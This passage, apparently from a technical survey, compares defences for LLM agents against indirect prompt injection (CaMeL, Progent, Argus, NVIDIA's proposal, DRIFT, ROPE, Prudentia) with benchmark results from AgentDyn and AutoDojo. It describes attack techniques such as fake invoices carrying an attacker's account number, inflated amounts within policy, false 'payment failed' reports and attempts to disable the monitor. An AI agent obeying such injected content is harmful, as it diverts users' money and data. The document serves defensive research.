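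Agent-Sentry also depends on the agent's model to report where each value came from, and an attacker may have influenced that model. Software can check whether a value appears word for word in the claimed source, but it can't determine how the model combined or reworded several sources. Even accurate provenance wouldn't solve the hardest case, a fake invoice that looks just like a real one, with the thief's account number in the usual place. Agent-Sentry acknowledges that such an invoice can get past the final judge.

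### Harm through permitted calls

An attacker who knows the policy can cause harm without violating it. The rule for the plumber allows payments of up to €600, so an attacker who changes the invoice from €480 to €600 makes the user overpay by €120. Xiang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user wants to pay a friend back for flowers and the agent looks up the price online. If the rule checks only the recipient, a false price on the web page can make the agent pay the wrong amount.

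Progent's rules also check each call separately and can't count earlier ones. If the attacker falsely reports that the first payment failed and the agent sends another €480, the second transfer satisfies the same rule. The policy writer could remove the permission once the plumber has been paid, but that relies on a model to make the change. A spending limit enforced by the bank would be more reliable.

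Free text is harder to restrict. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user wants the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy fixes the recipient but must leave the message text open, so Progent, like CaMeL, can't stop a misleading summary.

The same applies when the agent chooses among legitimate options. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent pick a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls a listing could put false information in it, which would fool a person too. That is a fair reason to exclude the attacks from a test of permissions, but when one succeeds, the user still gets the wrong hotel through a booking call that the policy correctly allowed.

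A tight policy therefore limits the harm, but how much depends on the task. An agent paying a single bill to a known payee might lose at most a hundred euros. If an agent can run any command on a developer's computer, allowing even one tool call can let it do almost anything.

### Enforcement in the operating system

A coding agent may have only one important tool, the shell, which runs typed commands. A command such as "run the tests" can start a script that starts other programs, but a check on the tool call covers only the first command. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or send data over a network, however the attacker worded the instruction that led to it.

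Argus works on Linux and needs no changes to the agent. A model lists the files and websites named in the request the user typed, and software discards any that don't appear there word for word. The agent may then work freely in its own folder. If one of its programs tries to send data elsewhere, change files outside that folder or delete files that existed before the session, Argus pauses that program until it has checked the action. If the check fails, Argus ends only that program, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

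Argus also roughly tracks where data has been. It marks any program that reads a sensitive file, such as a stored password, and the mark spreads to the files that program writes and the programs it starts. A marked program must pass a further check before sending data, even to a normally approved site. This links the steps of an attack that reads a password in one command and uploads it in another. A rule that looks at only one tool call at a time would miss that link.

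Argus is only partly deterministic. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, but a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges cases where the agent needs something the user didn't name.

Kashyap and colleagues tested it in November 2026 on 126 attack scenarios with real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. A false alarm means Argus flagged something during one of the 43 clean tasks.

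| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Argus | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The GPT-5.1 result isn't quite comparable with the others, because it includes 15 scenarios in which the attacker first tried to shut down Argus. None of those succeeded, and without them the rate would be about 44%. Utility barely changed for any model, falling by 0.7 percentage points on average, far better than Progent did with small models or on long tasks.

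Argus did best when an attack looked unusual at the operating-system level. It stopped every attempt to make GPT-5.1 run the attacker's commands, though all of those attempts succeeded without it. It did much worse when the attack used the same operations as ordinary work. When the attacker's text was in search results, 80% of attacks on GPT-5.1 still succeeded. In the six scenarios that tested Argus's own rules for approving connections, it stopped every attack on Opus 4.7 but didn't reduce the attacks' success rate on any of the other three models.

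With GPT-5.1, CaMeL allowed 45.2% of the attacks and had a utility of 77.0%, while Argus allowed 38.9% and had a utility of 98.2%. The shell is probably an awkward test for CaMeL, whose policies work best when each tool does one narrow thing. The comparison is weak evidence of how the two would perform on an agent that reads email and pays bills.

For such an agent, the kernel is a poor place to check. Argus evaluates a network connection mainly by its destination, and a payment to the plumber goes to the same bank server as a payment to the thief. The recipient and amount are visible in the tool call, where Progent can check them. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude attacks that work entirely through authorised operations, such as putting false content into a file the user asked the agent to edit. Moving the check from the tool call to the kernel doesn't help with those attacks, because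 the user requested the operation and only its content is forbidden.

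## NVIDIA's proposal: letting plans change without letting attackers change them

CaMeL's plan can't change once the agent starts reading. Progent lets a model revise its policy, but that model may read the attacker's text. In their March 2026 position paper, Xiang and colleagues aim to keep this flexibility without the exposure. They describe an agent whose plans and policies change during a task, and any model that approves a change sees only a short structured record of it, never the raw web page or email.

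The paper says the design isn't entirely new, since other defences already use many of its parts. It reports no tests of the full design, so the evidence on whether it would work comes from tests of related systems. Much of that evidence comes from overlapping teams. Chaowei Xiao, one of the paper's eight authors, also co-wrote AgentDyn, AutoDojo and the defence DRIFT.

### One cycle of the design

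In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a data-analysis agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. One cycle goes like this:

1. The orchestrator, a language model, turns the request into a plan and a policy. The plan might be to request the invoices from the service's web address and then draw a chart. The policy might let the agent read from that address and nowhere else.
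2. The plan and policy approver, usually another model, checks both and sends back anything unreasonable. It can also ask the user.
3. The executor, also a model, turns the next step of the plan into a tool call.
4. The policy enforcer allows or blocks the call. It can be ordinary software or a model, depending on how the policy is written, and it can also ask the user.
5. If the enforcer allows the call, it runs and the outside world returns a response. Otherwise, the executor gets a rejection.
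6. The executor processes the result and reports to the orchestrator, which may revise the plan and policy. The approver then checks the revision, and the cycle repeats.

The security decisions happen in steps 2, 4 and 6. In step 6, the system decides how much of the response to show each model. It can pass on the raw text, convert it into a safer form, or monitor it for anything unusual.

Suppose the billing service answers that the address no longer exists, because the company has replaced it. A useful agent would look up the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust how it reads the data. An agent with a fixed plan could only repeat the failed request. But the documentation is external data, so an attacker who had edited it could send the agent to their own server.

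Xiang and colleagues use this cycle to show what existing defences lack. CaMeL has no step 6, and Progent's step 6 gives raw responses to the model that rewrites the policy. PFI replaces external text with placeholders, which can hide information the task needs. DRIFT is probably the closest to the proposal. It plans from the user's request alone, then uses one model to remove suspicious text and another to decide whether the plan may change.

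### Why a fixed rule fails in both directions

Some plans can't be complete at the start. If a developer asks an agent to debug code by running the tests and fixing the failures, the agent can't know what to fix until it has read the first failure, and each fix can change what fails next.

The agent's permissions have the same problem. If a service crashes only when real customers use it, the evidence may be in a log file that nobody thought to include in the policy. The agent can't tell which other files it needs until it has read the log.

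A plan could include branches for likely errors, but nobody can list every error in advance. An attacker who controls the error message may also be able to choose which branch the agent follows, as Foerster and colleagues did with their fake cookie notice.

The clearest example is AgentDojo's payment tool. CaMeL's rule, as Xiang and colleagues paraphrase it, allows a payment only if the recipient comes solely from the user and is allowed to see all the details of the call. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill sent from a certain email address. The account number comes from the invoice, so the rule blocks the payment even though the user requested it.

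Although this rule is too strict for the invoice, it puts no limit on the amount, so it would allow the inflated repayment in the example of the friend's flowers. A spending limit low enough to prevent that overpayment would block most plumbers' bills.

The proposed remedy is to loosen the rule during the task when there is good evidence that an invoice is genuine, and tighten it when the amount turns out to come from a web page. Somebody still has to judge the evidence. For the plumber's invoice, the orchestrator might propose adding one account number to the policy and cite the email as its source. If the intruder has changed the number, this proposal looks just as reasonable as an honest one. But the design does turn a hidden manipulation into an explicit request, which the software can log or show to the user.

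### What a model judge would see

Xiang and colleagues think a model has to make some of these decisions. Software can easily enforce a rule against writing outside a folder, but it's hard to write a rule for deciding whether a new web address serves the user's task or adds a risky source. They compare this to writing rules about pixels to tell cats from dogs.

The usual objection is that an attacker can manipulate the judge too. NVIDIA's proposal therefore limits both what the judge reads and what it decides. The judge would receive a fixed-format record of the steps so far and the proposed change, and would decide only whether the user's task justifies that change. The researchers also expect that training a model to resist attacks on this one job would be easier than training it to resist attacks in every kind of text.

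They aim to make low-effort attacks fail and successful ones take real effort, but they don't promise perfect security. They point out that a human assistant sometimes falls for a phishing email but wouldn't obey an order in an unrelated social media post.

NVIDIA proposes two mechanisms for this. In the first, the model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and software searches for each one in the text the agent has received. In the plumber's case, the list would include the €5,000 transfer, which the software would trace to the email. The system could then block every instruction from an external source, or ask the user about each one.

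A third option is meant to interrupt the user less. Before opening a source, the agent predicts whether it should contain instructions. A program's "get started" page, for example, probably should. If the agent predicts none, the software rejects any it finds there. Otherwise, the software adds each new instruction to a structured record of the task, and the model judge decides whether the agent may follow it.

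This works only if the list is complete. Xiang and colleagues expect that training a model to report the instructions it means to follow will be easier than training it to ignore every malicious one, but they haven't tested this. They consider an attacker who tells the model to keep its instructions secret, and reply that this order is also an instruction, so the software can trace it if the model lists it. Their reply doesn't cover a model that obeys the order and leaves it off the list. Matching words can also fail, because the model may rephrase an instruction so that the search doesn't find it.

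One clear advantage of tracing over training a model to ignore attacks silently is that the system can stop trusting the rest of a document once it detects an attack there. Xiang and colleagues think it probably should do so in many settings. For example, if an invoice contains a hidden demand for €5,000, the system shouldn't take the account number for the legitimate payment from that invoice.

In the second mechanism, a model writes a small program, called a validator, to check each response. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the validator might accept a number only from the table's revenue cell for that quarter and reject anything except digits, commas and full stops. An instruction hidden in a paragraph on the page would then never reach the agent.

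A model that hasn't seen the page has to guess its layout, so the validator may reject a legitimate page that puts the figure somewhere else. But letting the model see the page first would expose it to the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues don't say how to resolve this.

### Whether a structured summary can carry an attack

A structured summary leaves an attacker little room for persuasion, but the attacker can still succeed by putting a false value in it. The revenue validator would accept a false figure in the right cell. A similar validator for invoices would accept the attacker's account number in the payee field because it has the right format. The list of intended instructions wouldn't help either, since it might contain only the user's instruction to pay the bill.

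Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to produce a very similar attack. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. AgentDojo's standard attack adds a message addressed to the AI assistant, and the detector PIGuard removes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looks like a bill, with a verification fee of 0.01, a payee account, and a notice that the payment destination has changed. PIGuard let all of it through, and an agent running GPT-4o-mini paid the attacker. A structured summary of that bill would probably have kept the harmful part, the payee account.

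An attacker's text can also survive inside a structured record. An entry for installing a software library has to name the library, and the attacker can choose the name. If the record has a field for the reason for the installation, the attacker may be able to influence that too. Shorter fields reduce this risk but give the judge less information. For example, a judge given only an old web address and a new one cannot tell whether the new one is genuine.

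Xiang and colleagues concede part of this when they discuss DRIFT, warning that an attacker may still be able to steer the agent's steps and mislead the judge even after DRIFT has removed suspicious text. AutoDojo's results suggest that this concern is justified. Its attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the standard attack, at 6.4% versus 2.6% on GPT-4o-mini and 9.0% versus 3.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those rates are still low, and DRIFT differs from the NVIDIA design in many details, but it is the most similar design that anyone has tested in this way.

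Qu and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the data the agent must read, and *J* the agent's decision. For any added text δ that shouldn't affect the right answer, they require

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

where ⊕ means adding the text to the data. They found that CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT don't enforce this. A fixed format would help, because it would drop the self-praise from their example of a paper under review. But the standard doesn't cover a false fact that bears on the answer, such as a false revenue figure.

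### AgentDyn: tasks that need a new plan

Only six of the 97 tasks in Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo require the agent to replan, so forbidding any change of plan would cause the agent to fail at most about 6% of them.

In AgentDyn, every task requires replanning. Li and colleagues also gave each task at least one helpful instruction from a third party, which the agent has to follow to finish. A bank holds a payment of more than $500 until the agent enters a code the bank has emailed. A code-hosting service tells the agent to fetch the latest version before uploading changes. In one shopping task, a friend emails the user her username and password and asks the user to buy her a light bulb, a message that would look suspicious to most people out of context.

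The tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's and involve about three applications instead of one. Length alone makes tasks harder to complete. An undefended GPT-4o agent under attack completed every two-step task, but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten steps.

Each table cell shows utility without an attack, then the attack success rate under AgentDojo's standard attack, with one attempt per case.

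| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 30.0% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% / 20.6% | 0% / 0% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 36.7% / 1.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% / 5.0% | 0% / 0% | 15.0% / 1.2% | 1.7% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 16.7% / 0.2% | 28.3% / 0.2% |

Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's scores of zero to its fixed program. DRIFT did better because it can approve departures from its initial plan, but it still lost much of the agent's utility. DRIFT completed only one task with GPT-5.1.

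Detectors had trouble for a different reason, because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. With Protect AI's detector in place, no model completed more than one of the 60 tasks.

These results support the case for replanning, but the test was harsher than real use because Li and colleagues told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which they had often stopped to do. In practice, a user could have approved some of the steps that a defence blocked.

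The attacks were also too weak to test newer models properly. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed most of the tasks and obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections, which makes none of the defences in the table look worthwhile. Hand-adapted attacks raised that rate only to 3.0%, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They also call Meta-SecAlign a more viable candidate for real use, because it completed 55% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. That recommendation is hard to accept, because the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the same model in 96% of cases.

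### AutoDojo: attacks that learn from their results

AutoDojo partly addresses the problem of weak attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes an injection, is told only how many times it worked, reasons about why, and writes another version. It does this six times for each target. The attacker isn't told which defence is running, and the same text has to work for several user requests. It is much weaker than the attackers Nasr and colleagues used, who knew the defence.

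The table shows the results on 389 AgentDojo cases from the banking, Slack and travel environments. "Static" means AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adaptive" means the best new injection that AutoDojo found.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: utility | Static | Adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Flash: utility | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
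| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 57.9% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | 28.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The adaptive rate is sometimes below the static one because Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to write a new attack. A real attacker could reuse the standard attack whenever it worked better.

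CaMeL resisted attacks best, with an attack success rate of at most 1.8% on any of the five models tested, but it completed only 26 to 53% of the tasks. Ma and colleagues ran it with its policies enabled, so the low utility fits what Garby and colleagues found on the banking tasks.

On GPT-4o-mini, Progent and DRIFT also did much better than the detectors. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard let through fewer of AutoDojo's attacks than DRIFT did, but had half the utility. The attack success rates for Progent and DRIFT may be too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against versions of both defences that used a cheaper supporting model, then tested them on versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who developed attacks directly against the GPT-4o versions could do better.

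### When the user leaves the action to the data

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to external content. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user has typed out. Others specify the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying a bill in a file. A few leave even the action open, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

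AutoDojo's attacks succeeded more often when the request left more open. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request gave every detail, 31.1% when it left out details, and 54.2% when it left the action open. An injection in a to-do list only has to look like another item, not like an order from the user.

Progent and DRIFT mostly avoided this pattern, with attack success rates of 11% or less for every kind of request on the three main models. But Ma and colleagues explain that, for many requests that leave the action open, these defences give the agent only tools that read data. This prevents the agent from doing what the attacker wants, but usually also from doing what the user's list says.

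The sample is also small. Only four tasks in the three AgentDojo environments in this test leave the action open, and they make up 24 attack cases. On another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent let AutoDojo's attacks through in five of the 24 cases.

A less restrictive approach lets the plan change but checks where important values came from. ROPE, a defence by some of the same researchers, blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as a recipient, comes from untrusted content. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against ROPE 2.9% of the time.

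This suggests that controlling values has a much smaller downside than controlling the plan, although the researchers were testing their own system. ROPE did worse on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where 11.4% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded. Its rule also has the same difficulty with the plumber's invoice as CaMeL's, because the account number comes from an email.

### Asking a person

Some questions have no technical answer. If a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, only the user knows whether "urgent" means a deadline within 24 hours or a particular label. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks a coding agent to look into a bug report that contains instructions to download and run a script to reproduce the bug. Running the script fits the task, but the script could also steal passwords, and human developers make the mistake of running such scripts too.

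The NVIDIA design can therefore involve a person when the approver checks a plan and when the enforcer checks an action. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the system ask most of its questions at the start of a task and learn the user's preferences over time, much as a new assistant would. They leave the details to future research. An agent that learns preferences would have to store them, and attackers can plant false preferences in an agent's memory.

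The main practical problem is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, tried to reduce the number of requests with an agent called Prudentia. It builds on FIDES, which several of the same researchers designed.

Unlike FIDES, Prudentia shows its planning model the labels and policies that the software enforces. Before opening untrusted data, the model has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

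Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes it trusted. For example, if an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions.

Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo by counting the actions that would have needed approval in the tasks each agent completed. The ordinary agent asked before every consequential action. The others asked only when an action broke a policy. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

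| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Total approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Label checks only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Most of the reduction in approvals here came from FIDES. Prudentia made a bigger difference with o4-mini, where it needed 19.2 approvals versus 36.8 for FIDES, or roughly one approval for every four completed tasks instead of one for every two. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, at 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

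They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents that uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and it needed one to four approvals per task on average. With Prudentia, no attack succeeded and no approvals were needed. Because the injected text no longer confused the planning model, Prudentia also completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the eighth.

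WASP is an easy test for this design, however. The user's only two requests are to post a comment and to upvote a post, and the agent can do both without reading anything a stranger wrote. AgentDyn's tasks would probably require many more approvals, because the agent has to follow a stranger's instructions to finish them.

Neither test measured how well people make these decisions. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in AgentDojo runs without attacks, and assumed that a person would always reject a malicious action. Software decides when to ask for approval, so an attacker can't prevent the approval prompt from appearing, but may be able to influence what it shows, such as the description of a payment. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the data's labels and origin, and leave the design of approval prompts to future work.

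Endorsement also makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose the user glances at the plumber's email, sees an ordinary invoice and endorses it. The hidden paragraph becomes trusted as well, so if the model obeys it, the €5,000 transfer goes through without another question. A request to approve the transfer itself would have shown the user the amount and recipient. For payments, that extra question seems worth the interruption, although it wouldn't help a user who doesn't know the plumber's real account number.
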